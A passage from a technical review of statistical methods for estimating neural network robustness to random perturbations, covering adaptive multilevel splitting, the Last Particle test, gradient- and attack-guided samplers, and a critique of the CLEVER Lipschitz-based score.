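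An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Plain sampling always has this property. For adaptive splitting, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove it in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, for any number of particles and any number replaced per round, under two conditions:

- every replacement is an independent draw from exactly the right conditional distribution;
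- the distribution of the score is continuous below the failure threshold, so that no single score value has a positive probability.

The first condition fails in practice. Bréhier and colleagues call it a severe limitation and say that Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce a bias and correlations between particles. Both vanish as the number of moves goes to infinity, but the proof doesn't establish how many moves are enough for a given network. Bréhier and colleagues expect the qualitative conclusions to carry over to real runs, and regard the idealized results as the best performance the algorithm could achieve.

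A classifier can break the second condition. A ReLU network gives constant scores wherever all the units in one layer are off, and a system that reports rounded probabilities may return the same score for a whole region of the ball. Particles in such a region tie, so ranking them no longer separates the promising ones from the rest. If all the particles have the same score, they all survive, the share in step 4 is 1 and the running estimate stops falling.

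Even without bias, a single run can give an estimate far from the true value. Webb and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times to measure the spread of its results. The spread reflects only random error. If every run uses too few moves, all 30 estimates can be close to the same wrong value.

### What an output of zero means

The basic algorithm does not terminate on its own when the violation probability is zero. The top tenth of the particles always scores a little higher than before, so the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm and return zero once the running estimate falls below P_min. The estimate can only decrease, so the final answer would be smaller still.

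A returned zero therefore means that the running estimate fell below P_min. It doesn't show that p is zero, or even that p is below P_min. Webb and colleagues call this result "probably-unsatisfiable", a term they adapt from formal verification, where a property is unsatisfiable if no input violates it. Unlike the clean-run bound of 3/N, the floor has no stated confidence.

In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set P_min at exp(−250), which is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With ρ = 0.1, a run takes 109 rounds to reach that level. Only the first round consists of independent draws from the input model, and if none of 10,000 such draws fails, p is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The remaining 105 orders of magnitude between that bound and P_min depend on the moves having explored each level properly. If the particles moved towards one part of the ball while the failures were in another, the estimate can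 fall below P_min even though p is far above it.

A positive output is much firmer evidence because it comes with misclassified particles. These show that a violation exists, though its probability is still an estimate.

A robust image takes the most computation to test, because the run has to continue down to the floor, P_min. A tester who only wants to know whether p is below one in a million can set P_min to 10⁻⁶ and stop after about seven rounds.

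### Tests against exhaustive sampling

Webb and colleagues published their experiments in 2018–19, on networks that were small even then. The first experiment used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars on given trajectories will collide. The benchmark includes 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and it is small enough for a formal verifier to establish that 172 can be violated and 328 can't. Webb and colleagues ran splitting with 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves and ρ = 0.1, and compared it with 10¹⁰ plain samples per property.

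Splitting found violations of all 172 violable properties, while plain sampling missed eight of those with the rarest violations. Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties, but this doesn't test either method, because those properties have no violations to find.

A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and a plain sampling run took about three minutes. Webb and colleagues describe the speed-up as several orders of magnitude for properties whose violations are not rare, but these times differ only by a factor of 60. The comparison also overstates the advantage of splitting for common violations, because estimating a probability of 1% does not require 10¹⁰ samples. A better argument for splitting is that it found the eight rarest violations.

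The estimated probabilities agreed closely with plain sampling wherever Webb and colleagues could check them. Their detailed comparison covers only properties with a violation probability above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, for which 10¹⁰ samples produce more than 3,000 failures. Violations certainly exist for the eight properties where plain sampling found none, but there is no failure count to check their estimated probabilities against.

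Changing the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000 made no discernible difference to the estimates. Raising ρ to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rarer violations, although in the idealized theory a larger ρ improves estimates by reducing their variance. The bias probably arises because a larger ρ requires more levels, and imperfect moves can add error at each one. For a probability of one in a million, ρ = 0.5 requires about 20 levels, compared with six for ρ = 0.1. The effect of the number of moves supports this explanation. Increasing the moves per particle from 100 to 1,000 hardly mattered with ρ = 0.1, but more moves clearly improved the estimates with the larger values of ρ.

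### Image classifiers

With more inputs, the number of moves mattered even at ρ = 0.1. Webb and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, whose colour images have about four times as many inputs. They drew perturbations uniformly from l∞ balls of several sizes around ten test images and used 10,000 particles. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling, they compared the results with estimates from 5 × 10⁹ plain samples.

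On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Comparable results on CIFAR-10 required more moves, and Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000. The number of moves mattered more when failures were rarer. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while each plain estimate took about 20 minutes.

The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters. A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier ones. It classified images from CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Memory limited the run to 300 particles. Splitting took five to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about an hour for five million samples. The two methods again agreed where both worked.

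By the ideal formula, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ from 300 particles has a relative error of 55%. Webb and colleagues report error bars that are barely visible, but an error of 55% is hard to see on a scale that covers many orders of magnitude. This precision is enough to decide whether a failure probability is nearer 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰, but not to rank two networks whose probabilities differ by a factor of 1.5.

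The agreement with plain sampling also covers only the part of each curve above about 10⁻⁵, because five million samples give too few failures for a usable count below that. For smaller probabilities, Webb and colleagues checked that the estimates converged as the number of moves increased, using the run with the most moves as the reference. This is a reasonable test of whether the particles explore the region they have reached, but it can't detect a separate region of failures that all the runs missed.

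### Comparison with certificates

The last experiment followed a network during robust training. Wong and Kolter's (2018) method calculates an outer bound on all the outputs that perturbations of a given size can produce, and trains the network to do well on the worst point within that bound. If that point still has the right label, the image is certified as robust to perturbations of that size. Webb and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 passes through the data with ordinary training, then for another 100 with this method, gradually raising the l∞ radius from 0.01 to 0.1. During training, they estimated the violation probability of 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

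Robust training made violations rarer at a radius of 0.2. It could improve little at 0.1, because random perturbations already seldom fooled the ordinary network. At 0.3 the network began to get worse after about 20 passes, so robustness to small perturbations did not simply extend to larger ones. Individual images varied widely, and one was still not robust at 0.1 when training ended. Certificates would not have revealed most of these changes, because an image either has a certificate or lacks one.

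Webb and colleagues then compared the share of images certified as robust at 0.1 with the share for which splitting returned zero. The certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust images, because the outer bound is loose and leaves some robust images uncertified. The share with a zero estimate is an upper bound, because splitting always returns zero for a robust image and finds an adversarial example whenever its estimate is positive.

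This upper bound is sound, but it may be far too high. Lowering P_min can make it arbitrarily tighter, as Webb and colleagues say, but only if the particles can reach the remaining adversarial examples. If those examples have zero probability under the input model, or if the scores lead the particles elsewhere, lowering P_min only makes the run longer.

Splitting was clearly more practical than the certificates. It worked at every radius and every stage of robust training, while the certificates needed so much memory that Webb and colleagues could not compute them at radius 0.2 or 0.3, or at 0.1 before the 32nd pass. They therefore had no certificate to check the finding that the ordinary network was already mostly robust at 0.1. That finding concerns random perturbations, not ones chosen by an attacker.

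Webb and colleagues acknowledge that splitting misses counterexamples whose total probability is below P_min or exactly zero, and an effective adversary may still exploit these. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) extend the approach from single images to whole networks and describe their measure as a complement to worst-case robustness, not a replacement.

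Their example is a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where the noise comes from the equipment. If no perturbation can fool the network on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%, it would misdiagnose many patients. A second network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall would be safer, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans. Plain sampling is enough to choose between the two, because a few fragile images usually account for most of the average failure rate over a dataset, and their failures are easy to measure. Splitting is useful for estimating the failure rate on an individual input when failures are too rare for plain sampling to count.

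## Splitting as a statistical test, and faster variants

PROVERO uses plain sampling to decide whether a violation probability is below the critical probability p_c, which takes too many samples when p_c is very small. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, answer the same question with a form of splitting that can run on as few as two particles. Unlike the estimates of Webb and colleagues, their test bounds the chance of accepting an unsafe network, assuming the particles move well.

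### Removing one particle at a time

The algorithm, Last Particle, comes from Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, who demonstrated it on a problem in digital watermarking. As a robustness test it works as follows:

1. Draw N images from the input model and query the classifier at each.
2. Find the particle with the lowest score. That score is the new level.
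3. If the level is above zero, stop and reject the network. Every particle is now misclassified.
4. Otherwise, discard the lowest particle, copy one of the others, and move the copy t times, refusing any move that doesn't score above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the level is still not above zero at the m-th step, accept.

The moves are simpler than those of Webb and colleagues. Tit and colleagues describe each perturbed image by a list g of independent standard normal numbers and propose

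g′ = (g + b z) / √(1 + b²),

where z is a fresh list of normal numbers and b sets the step size. If g is standard normal, so is g′, and a move from one to the other is exactly as likely as the move back. The algorithm therefore needs no density ratio and only has to check the score. With b near zero the copy hardly moves, and with a large b it becomes almost a fresh draw, which the algorithm will usually refuse. The algorithm tunes b to keep the refusal rate roughly constant.

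For the uniform distribution over an l∞ ball, pixel i changes by ε(2Φ(gᵢ) − 1), where gᵢ is its standard normal sample and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. (The paper prints the inverse of Φ, evidently by mistake.) For an l2 ball, one draws two more normal samples than there are pixels, scales the resulting vector to Euclidean length ε and drops two of the coordinates.

### Why the steps follow a Poisson process

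The scores rise at a different pace for every network, but there is a scale on which the pace is always the same. Measure each level L by how rare it is:

Λ(L) = −ln Pr[ s(X) ≥ L ].

This starts at zero and grows by 2.3 whenever the level becomes ten times harder to reach. Misclassification begins at ln(1/p).

The share of all perturbed images that score at least as high as a randomly drawn one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, just as a random person's height percentile is. The negative logarithm of this share has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the N particles start at independent, exponentially distributed positions on the scale. The lowest of them is on average 1/N from the start of the scale.

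Exponential variables are also memoryless. If a particle is known to lie beyond some point, its remaining distance has the same distribution as its original distance. So after the algorithm removes the lowest particle and draws a replacement from above the level, the N particles are again at independent exponential distances, now measured from the new level. Each step raises the level by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N, so the successive levels form a Poisson process.

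The number of particles removed before the level reaches misclassification therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), regardless of the number of pixels or the shape of the failure region. The result requires the score to have a continuous distribution, a condition that slides from the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2014), state with the result.

A network with a large p should reach misclassification early, so a long run without reaching it is evidence that p is small. To limit wrong acceptances to a rate α, Tit and colleagues choose the smallest m for which

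Pr[ Poisson( N ln(1/p_c) ) ≥ m ] ≤ α.

If p is above p_c, the mean is lower and a run of m steps is even less likely, so the limit holds for every unsafe p.

### From 138 steps to 167

With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, a network exactly at the threshold reaches misclassification after 2 × ln(10³⁰) ≈ 138 removals on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The probability that such a network lasts 167 steps, with one removal per step, is slightly less than 1%, so m is 167. Each step moves one particle t times. With t = 50, a typical setting for Tit and colleagues, a full run takes 8,350 queries.

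Plain sampling could support the same claim at a 1% error rate with ln(100)/p_c samples and no failures. The two methods compare as follows at that error rate.

| p_c | Steps with N = 2 | Steps with N = 20 | Plain samples without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 64 | 512 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 167 | 1,470 | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |

The number of steps grows with ln(1/p_c), while the number of plain samples grows with 1/p_c. Lowering the threshold by 20 orders of magnitude takes 2.6 times as many steps but 10²⁰ times as many plain samples. Tightening the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only ten steps to the run of 167.

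With more particles, the test is less likely to reject a network whose violation probability is already below p_c. At p_c = 10⁻³⁰, a network needs a violation probability of about 10⁻³⁶ to have an even chance of passing with two particles, but only about 10⁻³² with 20. Tit and colleagues don't consider this strictness a fault, because any network the test rejects does have adversarial examples.

Two particles are useless for measuring p, however. When the test rejects a network, it also reports an estimate, (1 − 1/N) raised to the number of removals, which with N = 2 means halving for each one. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run removes 46 particles and reports 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 7,000 times too low. The estimate is unbiased only because a few runs give very high values. (Dividing the removals by N and taking e to minus that number gives 10⁻¹⁰ in the typical run.)

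Tit and colleagues report using four orders of magnitude fewer queries than Webb and colleagues. Nearly all of that reduction comes from using two particles and 50 moves instead of roughly 1,000 of each. For the same relative error and the same number of moves per particle, the ideal formulas give Last Particle only about 40% fewer queries than splitting with ρ = 0.1. Someone who wants only a yes-or-no answer can still get the larger reduction, provided that 50 moves are enough.

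### What the guarantee assumes

The error limit holds for any number of particles, even two, but only if each replacement is an independent draw from the images above the level. A copy moved a limited number of times only approximates such a draw. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the moves, the levels approach their ideal distribution exponentially fast as the number of moves grows. An exponential rate can still be very slow, so 50 moves may not be enough.

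This matters more with two particles, because there is only one survivor to copy. Unless the copy moves far from the survivor, both particles explore the same part of the ball and the run amounts to a single walk.

Slow movement also tends to produce the dangerous error. If the algorithm rejects all 50 moves, the copy has the same score as the survivor and the level stops rising, but the step still counts towards m. If this keeps happening, the published procedure accepts the network after 167 steps without making any progress. A flat region of the score has the same effect. In Webb and colleagues' algorithm, tied particles stop the running estimate from falling, so a stalled run doesn't by itself lead to a verdict of safety. Tuning the step size makes a complete standstill less likely, but it does so by shortening the steps.

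However badly the particles move, the test always produces misclassified images when it rejects, and it always accepts an image that has no adversarial examples. Tit and colleagues therefore call the test complete but not sound. Even with perfect moves, acceptance is only evidence that p is below p_c, and adversarial examples rarer than that may still exist.

### Tests against verifiers

For aircraft collision avoidance, Tit and colleagues could compare their answers with those of the verifier ERAN in its complete mode. They tested 45 small ACAS Xu networks against five properties that the outputs should satisfy, 225 cases in all, using two particles, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰.

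| | ERAN certified | ERAN did not certify | ERAN infeasible | ERAN timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Particle accepted | 107 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Last Particle rejected | 0 | 103 | 4 | 0 |

The test always agrees with the verifier on the 107 certified cases, since a case without violations always passes. The second column is more informative, as it shows that the test accepted nine of the 112 cases that the verifier had refused. The test rejected four of the six cases that ERAN left open, and these rejections are conclusive because the particles are counterexamples. Last Particle was also faster on four of the five properties.

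Tit and colleagues blame the nine false acceptances on a p_c that was not low enough, but it is more likely that the violations were larger than p_c and the particles failed to reach them. These networks have only five inputs, so a box-shaped region that fills less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input range must be narrower than 10⁻¹⁰ of that range in at least one direction, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can normally resolve. The decisions were identical over ten runs, but every run used 40 moves, so they could all have failed in the same way. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves, Webb and colleagues missed none of 172 violable properties on their own collision benchmark.

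On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared against DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that propagates bounds through a network's layers. They used four networks, uniform l∞ noise, 40 moves and p_c = 10⁻³⁵.

| l∞ radius | DeepPoly certified | Last Particle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

Last Particle took about one second per image and DeepPoly six to nine. As in Webb and colleagues' comparison with certificates, the two methods bound the share of images that are truly robust. At radius 0.1, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 22% and Last Particle an upper bound of 85%. The experiment can't narrow this range. DeepPoly may have missed many robust images because its bounds are loose, or Last Particle may have accepted many fragile ones. Running a complete verifier or a strong attack on the 63% of images that Last Particle accepted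 and DeepPoly didn't certify could help to settle which explanation is right.

Both methods can be right about the same image, since one tests whether any adversarial example exists and the other tests whether they are common. Suppose the margin is linear in the pixels and every pixel affects it equally. Random changes to 784 pixels then largely cancel, so a violation probability of 10⁻³⁵ corresponds to a minimum distortion of only about a quarter of the radius. At radius 0.1, Last Particle could correctly accept an image that an attacker can cause to be misclassified by changing each pixel by 0.026.

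The largest experiment used ImageNet photographs and two standard classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet50, with 100 correctly classified images for each. With p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves, the test averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 queries per image, depending on the network and radius. At radius 0.02 it accepted 71% of images for MobileNet and 81% for ResNet50, and at 0.06 it accepted 50% and 59%. Larger radii took fewer queries because more runs found a misclassified image and stopped early.

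This takes very little computation for networks of that size, but there was no verifier to check the acceptances. The number of moves is also a worry. Webb and colleagues needed more moves as the number of inputs grew, whereas Tit and colleagues used half as many for photographs as for digits. The two algorithms move their particles differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but with 20 moves in a space of some 150,000 pixel values, the result depends heavily on the assumption of good mixing.

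Runs are also slow for the number of queries they make. A run on a photograph took between 14 and 34 seconds, because each move has to wait for the result of the last one, while a graphics processor is most efficient when it does many computations at once. Tit and colleagues make better use of the processor by testing several images in parallel.

### Moves that follow the gradient

When an input is close to being misclassified, a random step rarely raises the score, so the algorithm wastes many queries on moves that it rejects. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients to choose better moves. According to Zhao, its sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which generates moves using equations from mechanics.

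Picture the perturbation as a ball rolling over a landscape that is lower wherever the sampler should spend more time. Each move gives the ball a random push and follows its path for several short steps, with a new gradient at each one to find the slope. The algorithm then accepts or refuses the end point, which corrects for errors in following the path. One such move can carry a particle much further than a random step and still have a good chance of acceptance. (A hard cut-off at a score level has no slope to follow. A sampler can replace it with a penalty that grows as the score falls further below zero, and make the penalty stricter in stages.)

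The 2023 paper calls its estimator highly efficient, though it may not save computation on every network. Finding the gradient with respect to the image roughly doubles the computation per query, so a path of ten gradient-guided steps takes about as much computation as 20 random moves. The path saves computation if it replaces more than 20 random moves, which is most plausible for large images on which random moves mix slowly.

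The drawback is that this estimator needs gradients and therefore, like CLEVER, access to the network itself, whereas Last Particle needs only scores. The gradients must also be informative, and in some defended networks they aren't. Poor gradients can leave the particles almost stationary in the short run, so a finite run may miss failures that exist. They don't distort the sampler's long-run distribution, because the acceptance step corrects for them.

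Gradient-guided splitting has since spread beyond images to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) combines adaptive levels with Langevin moves, which take a single gradient step with added noise.

### Starting from an attack

If an attack can find a misclassified image in seconds, there is little reason to search for one with particles. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use attacks to choose where to sample.

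The idea comes from structural engineering. It expresses the noise in standard normal variables, as Last Particle does, so that the most likely perturbations are those closest to the origin. The failure closest to the origin, at distance β, is then the most probable failure point, g\*. Engineers' simplest estimate, the first-order reliability method (FORM), treats the failure boundary as flat at that point and gives p ≈ Φ(−β). *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French defence company Thales, offers both FORM and importance sampling, and can find g\* with off-the-shelf adversarial attacks.

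In the standard form of importance sampling, the sampler draws perturbations from a normal distribution centred on g\* instead of the origin. It gives each failure g the weight

w(g) = exp( β²/2 − g · g\* ),

which is the ratio of the original density to the new one, and averages the weights, with zero for every sample that doesn't fail. If the boundary is flat and β is 6, p is about 10⁻⁹. Half of the new samples fail, and about 700 of them estimate p to within 10%. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹.

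Real boundaries bend, and in many dimensions even a slight bend can change p by orders of magnitude. Suppose there are 784 normal numbers, β is 6, and the boundary curves towards the original image by 0.005 times the squared sideways distance from g\*. For random noise that squared distance is about 783, so the boundary is typically 3.9 units closer than FORM assumes, and p is about 2% instead of 10⁻⁹. If the boundary curves away by the same amount, p is about 10⁻²². Importance sampling can in principle correct for the bend because it queries the real network, but when its centre is badly placed, most of the probability comes from samples it rarely draws.

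Tit and Furon report accurate estimates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. Curvature is probably part of the reason, since an ImageNet image has about 150,000 numbers and a bend some 200 times slighter than on MNIST would have the same effect. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the strength of the attack. An attack that finds the wrong failure region can leave a more important one almost unsampled, and the resulting underestimate may show no sign of being wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this danger for importance sampling on black-box systems.

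Later work on rare events in general tries to make the starting point matter less. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) samples from a mixture of normal distributions, which it first places for broad coverage and then refines. It also treats splitting as a natural baseline and notes that gradient-guided samplers are harder to apply to black boxes. In robustness research, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) builds a training objective from the violation probability of Webb and colleagues.

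We know less about how these estimators compare with one another than about how each compares with plain sampling. In a survey, Zhao listed 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and found no benchmark for the field. Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark later in 2025, but it ranks trained models and doesn't show which estimator gets closest to the true probability for a given number of queries.

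## CLEVER: estimating a local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a distance within which there should be no misclassified perturbations, whereas sampling and splitting estimate how common such perturbations are. Weng and colleagues combined a theorem that converts the largest gradient norm near an image into a safe distance with a statistical fit that estimates that norm from sampled gradients. The theorem is sound, so most doubts about CLEVER concern the fit.

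### A safe distance from the steepest gradient

For an image x, let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of the predicted class c over another class j. At the original image x₀ the lead equals the margin, g. Class j can't overtake c while the lead is positive. The local Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which the lead can change anywhere in the ball of radius R:

L = max ‖∇g(x)‖_q over all x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ R, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

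Here the lp norm measures perturbations, and its dual, the lq norm, measures gradients. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of l∞ is l1, the sum of the absolute values, because changing every pixel by ε can change a linear function by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries.

The theorem states that no perturbation smaller than min(g/L, R) lets j overtake c. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues give a short proof:

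1. Take such a perturbation δ. The straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ stays inside the ball.
2. By the mean value theorem, some point z on that line satisfies g(x₀ + δ) = g + ∇g(z)·δ.
3. By Hölder's inequality, the last term is at least −‖∇g(z)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and therefore at least −L‖δ‖_p.
4. So g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g − L‖δ‖_p, which is positive because ‖δ‖_p is less than g/L.

If the smallest such distance over all the other classes is r, then no perturbation smaller than r changes the prediction.

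Suppose the margin is 4 and L is 10 in a ball of radius 0.5. The margin can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, so the image must move at least 4/10 = 0.4 before the margin reaches zero. If the ball had radius 0.3 and the same L, the bound would be only 0.3, because the gradient may be steeper outside the ball.

The minimum distortion can be much larger than 0.4, since the bound assumes the steepest gradient all the way and in the worst direction. Overestimating L only makes the bound more cautious, but underestimating it gives a bound larger than the theorem guarantees. If L is really 20, the guaranteed distance is only 0.2, not 0.4.

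A ReLU network has no gradient at the points where a unit switches on or off. Weng and colleagues show that the bound still holds, because a straight line crosses finitely many of these points and the argument works on each piece between them. The formula gives a certificate when L is replaced by a proven upper limit, but CLEVER only estimates L.

### Three laws for the largest value

Finding L exactly means maximising the gradient norm over a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The largest norm among sampled gradients can never exceed L and may be far below it. Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate how far below L it is.

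Extreme value theory does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. The average of many independent draws is approximately normal for almost any distribution of the draws. The maximum of many draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, also has few possible limits. If it settles into any non-trivial distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families:

| Law | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Upper limit | Example of draws that lead to it |
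|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp( −exp( −(y − a)/b ) ) | none | normally distributed numbers |
| Fréchet | exp( −((y − a)/b)⁻ᶜ ) for y > a | none | heavy-tailed quantities, such as large incomes |
| Reverse Weibull | exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ) for y < a | a | uniformly distributed numbers |

In each formula, a sets the location, b the scale and c the shape.

Uniform draws between 0 and 1 illustrate the third law. The largest of n draws falls below 1 − t/n with probability (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵗ when n is large. This is a reverse Weibull law with a = 1 and c = 1. Someone with only a list of such maxima could fit the law to them and recover the limit of 1, even though no draw reached it.

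Because gradient norms in the ball have an upper limit, L, Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull law to the largest sampled norms and use its endpoint, a, to estimate L. Boundedness rules out the Fréchet law but not the Gumbel law, which has no finite endpoint. The maxima of a bounded distribution follow the Gumbel law if the distribution thins out fast enough near its limit, so Weng and colleagues' argument that a bounded quantity must have a limit law with a finite endpoint is not quite right.

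### The algorithm and its cost

To compute a score against one target class j, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw 1,024 images uniformly from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the lead at each image by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
3. Record the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat until there are 500 of these batch maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull law to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
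6. Return min(g/a, R).

The original experiments used these batch numbers and R = 5. An untargeted score, which allows any change of label, is the smallest of the scores against the other classes.

One targeted score takes 512,000 gradients, computed in 500 batches of 1,024. On a graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, two ImageNet classifiers. All 500 batches would take about 24 and 74 minutes for a single image and target. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, which shows that the fit is stable but not that the estimate is correct.

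Replacing backpropagation with finite differences, which take 785 queries for one MNIST gradient, multiplies the cost of a full run.

| Images | Input values | Queries per gradient | Queries for 512,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 785 | 4.0 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,073 | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 150,529 | 7.7 × 10¹⁰ |

At 0.003 seconds per query, the speed used earlier for plain sampling, the ImageNet queries would take more than seven years for one image. Each query returns the scores for all classes, so an untargeted score would need no extra queries.

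### From the theorem to the estimate

The theorem requires a value at least as large as L, but the fitted endpoint may be smaller. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses masked gradients, and CLEVER's inventors have replied to it. The estimate can also be wrong on ordinary networks.

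Weng and colleagues justify the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted distribution and the observed maxima. At least 93% of the fits for every network passed at the 5% level, and usually almost all did. They conclude that the endpoint is a good estimate of L.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the test, like RoMA's normality test, can't check the curve beyond the data, and the endpoint lies beyond every observed maximum. Suppose the gradient norm is at most 10 except in a hundred-millionth of the ball, where it reaches 40. In 199 runs out of 200, none of the 512,000 samples lands in that region. The fit can then look perfect and put the endpoint near 10. With a margin of 4, the score is about 0.4, but the theorem guarantees only 0.1.

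The test was also too lenient. At the 5% level, it should reject about one correct fit in 20, but it rejected none in 40 of the 66 combinations of network, target and norm. This is probably because the usual p-values are calculated for a distribution chosen in advance, whereas Weng and colleagues fitted their distribution to the same maxima they tested it on.

The limit theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks. Such a network has a single gradient for each combination of units that are on or off, so the gradient norm can take only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues show this for networks with one hidden layer. With two inputs and three hidden units, for example, three lines divide the input plane into at most seven regions, each with a single gradient.

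If the gradient norm takes its largest value on a positive share of the ball, the maximum of a large enough batch almost certainly equals that value. Nearly all the batch maxima are then the same number, and no rescaling gives them a reverse Weibull distribution. The plain maximum would be the right estimate, and the fit could only add error.

A large network has so many regions that half a million samples may never show this. The sampled gradient norms can look continuous, and a reverse Weibull curve may fit them well. But then the curve only describes the sampled values, and the limit theorem gives no reason to trust the curve's endpoint.

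Smooth networks avoid this problem, but the shape c of their reverse Weibull law can be very large. Suppose that the gradient norm has a single peak in the ball and falls off roughly quadratically in every direction. The share of the ball where the norm is within t of its peak is then proportional to t^(d/2), where d is the number of input values. The exponent d/2 equals c, so c is 392 for an MNIST image. With c this large, the law is almost identical to a Gumbel law, and telling the two apart would take hundreds of thousands of batch maxima, far more than the 500 that CLEVER has.

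The samples also lie too far from the original image. In 784 dimensions, a uniform sample from an l2 ball of radius 5 is almost always close to the surface. The closest of 512,000 samples would typically be about 4.92 from the original image, or about 4.9996 for an ImageNet photograph. The C&W attack found adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network at an average distance of about 2. CLEVER therefore estimates the steepest gradient between the image and its adversarial examples from gradients measured much farther away.

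If L were exact, a larger ball could only make g/L smaller and the bound more cautious. With sampled gradients, a larger ball can also make the score too high if the gradient is larger near the image than at the ball's surface. A smaller ball brings the samples closer to the image, but it also caps the score at a smaller R.

The radius is even less suitable for l∞ perturbations, since no pixel can change by more than 1 between two valid images. If the algorithm samples as described, with R = 5, practically none of its samples are valid images.

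### The 2018 results

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer, an ordinary seven-layer convolutional network and two defended versions of that convolutional network. The defences were defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, and bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

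They compared the scores with the distortions found by C&W and by I-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the signs of the gradient. Each image had three target classes: the least likely one, a random one and the runner-up. Both attacks always succeeded, so a score above either distortion can't be a lower bound on the smallest distortion that reaches the target class.

For comparison, they also ran an older estimator, which they call SLOPE. Wood and Zhang developed it in 1996 for functions of one variable. It applies extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of sampled points, so it needs no gradients. The table shows average l2 results for the least likely class.

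| Network | C&W distortion | CLEVER | SLOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.377 | 1.257 | 9.947 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.644 | 1.532 | 10.628 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.349 | 3.312 | 52.058 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.836 | 0.156 | 2.630 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 | not run |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 | not run |
| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 | not run |

SLOPE is unusable here because its estimate on the bounded-ReLU network is 22 times the distance at which an attack succeeded. The cause is probably the number of dimensions. The slope between two random points measures only the component of the gradient along the line that joins them, and in 784 dimensions that component is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's full length. Even the largest of many such slopes falls far below L, which makes the estimated safe distance far too large. CLEVER avoids this error by measuring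 the whole gradient at each point.

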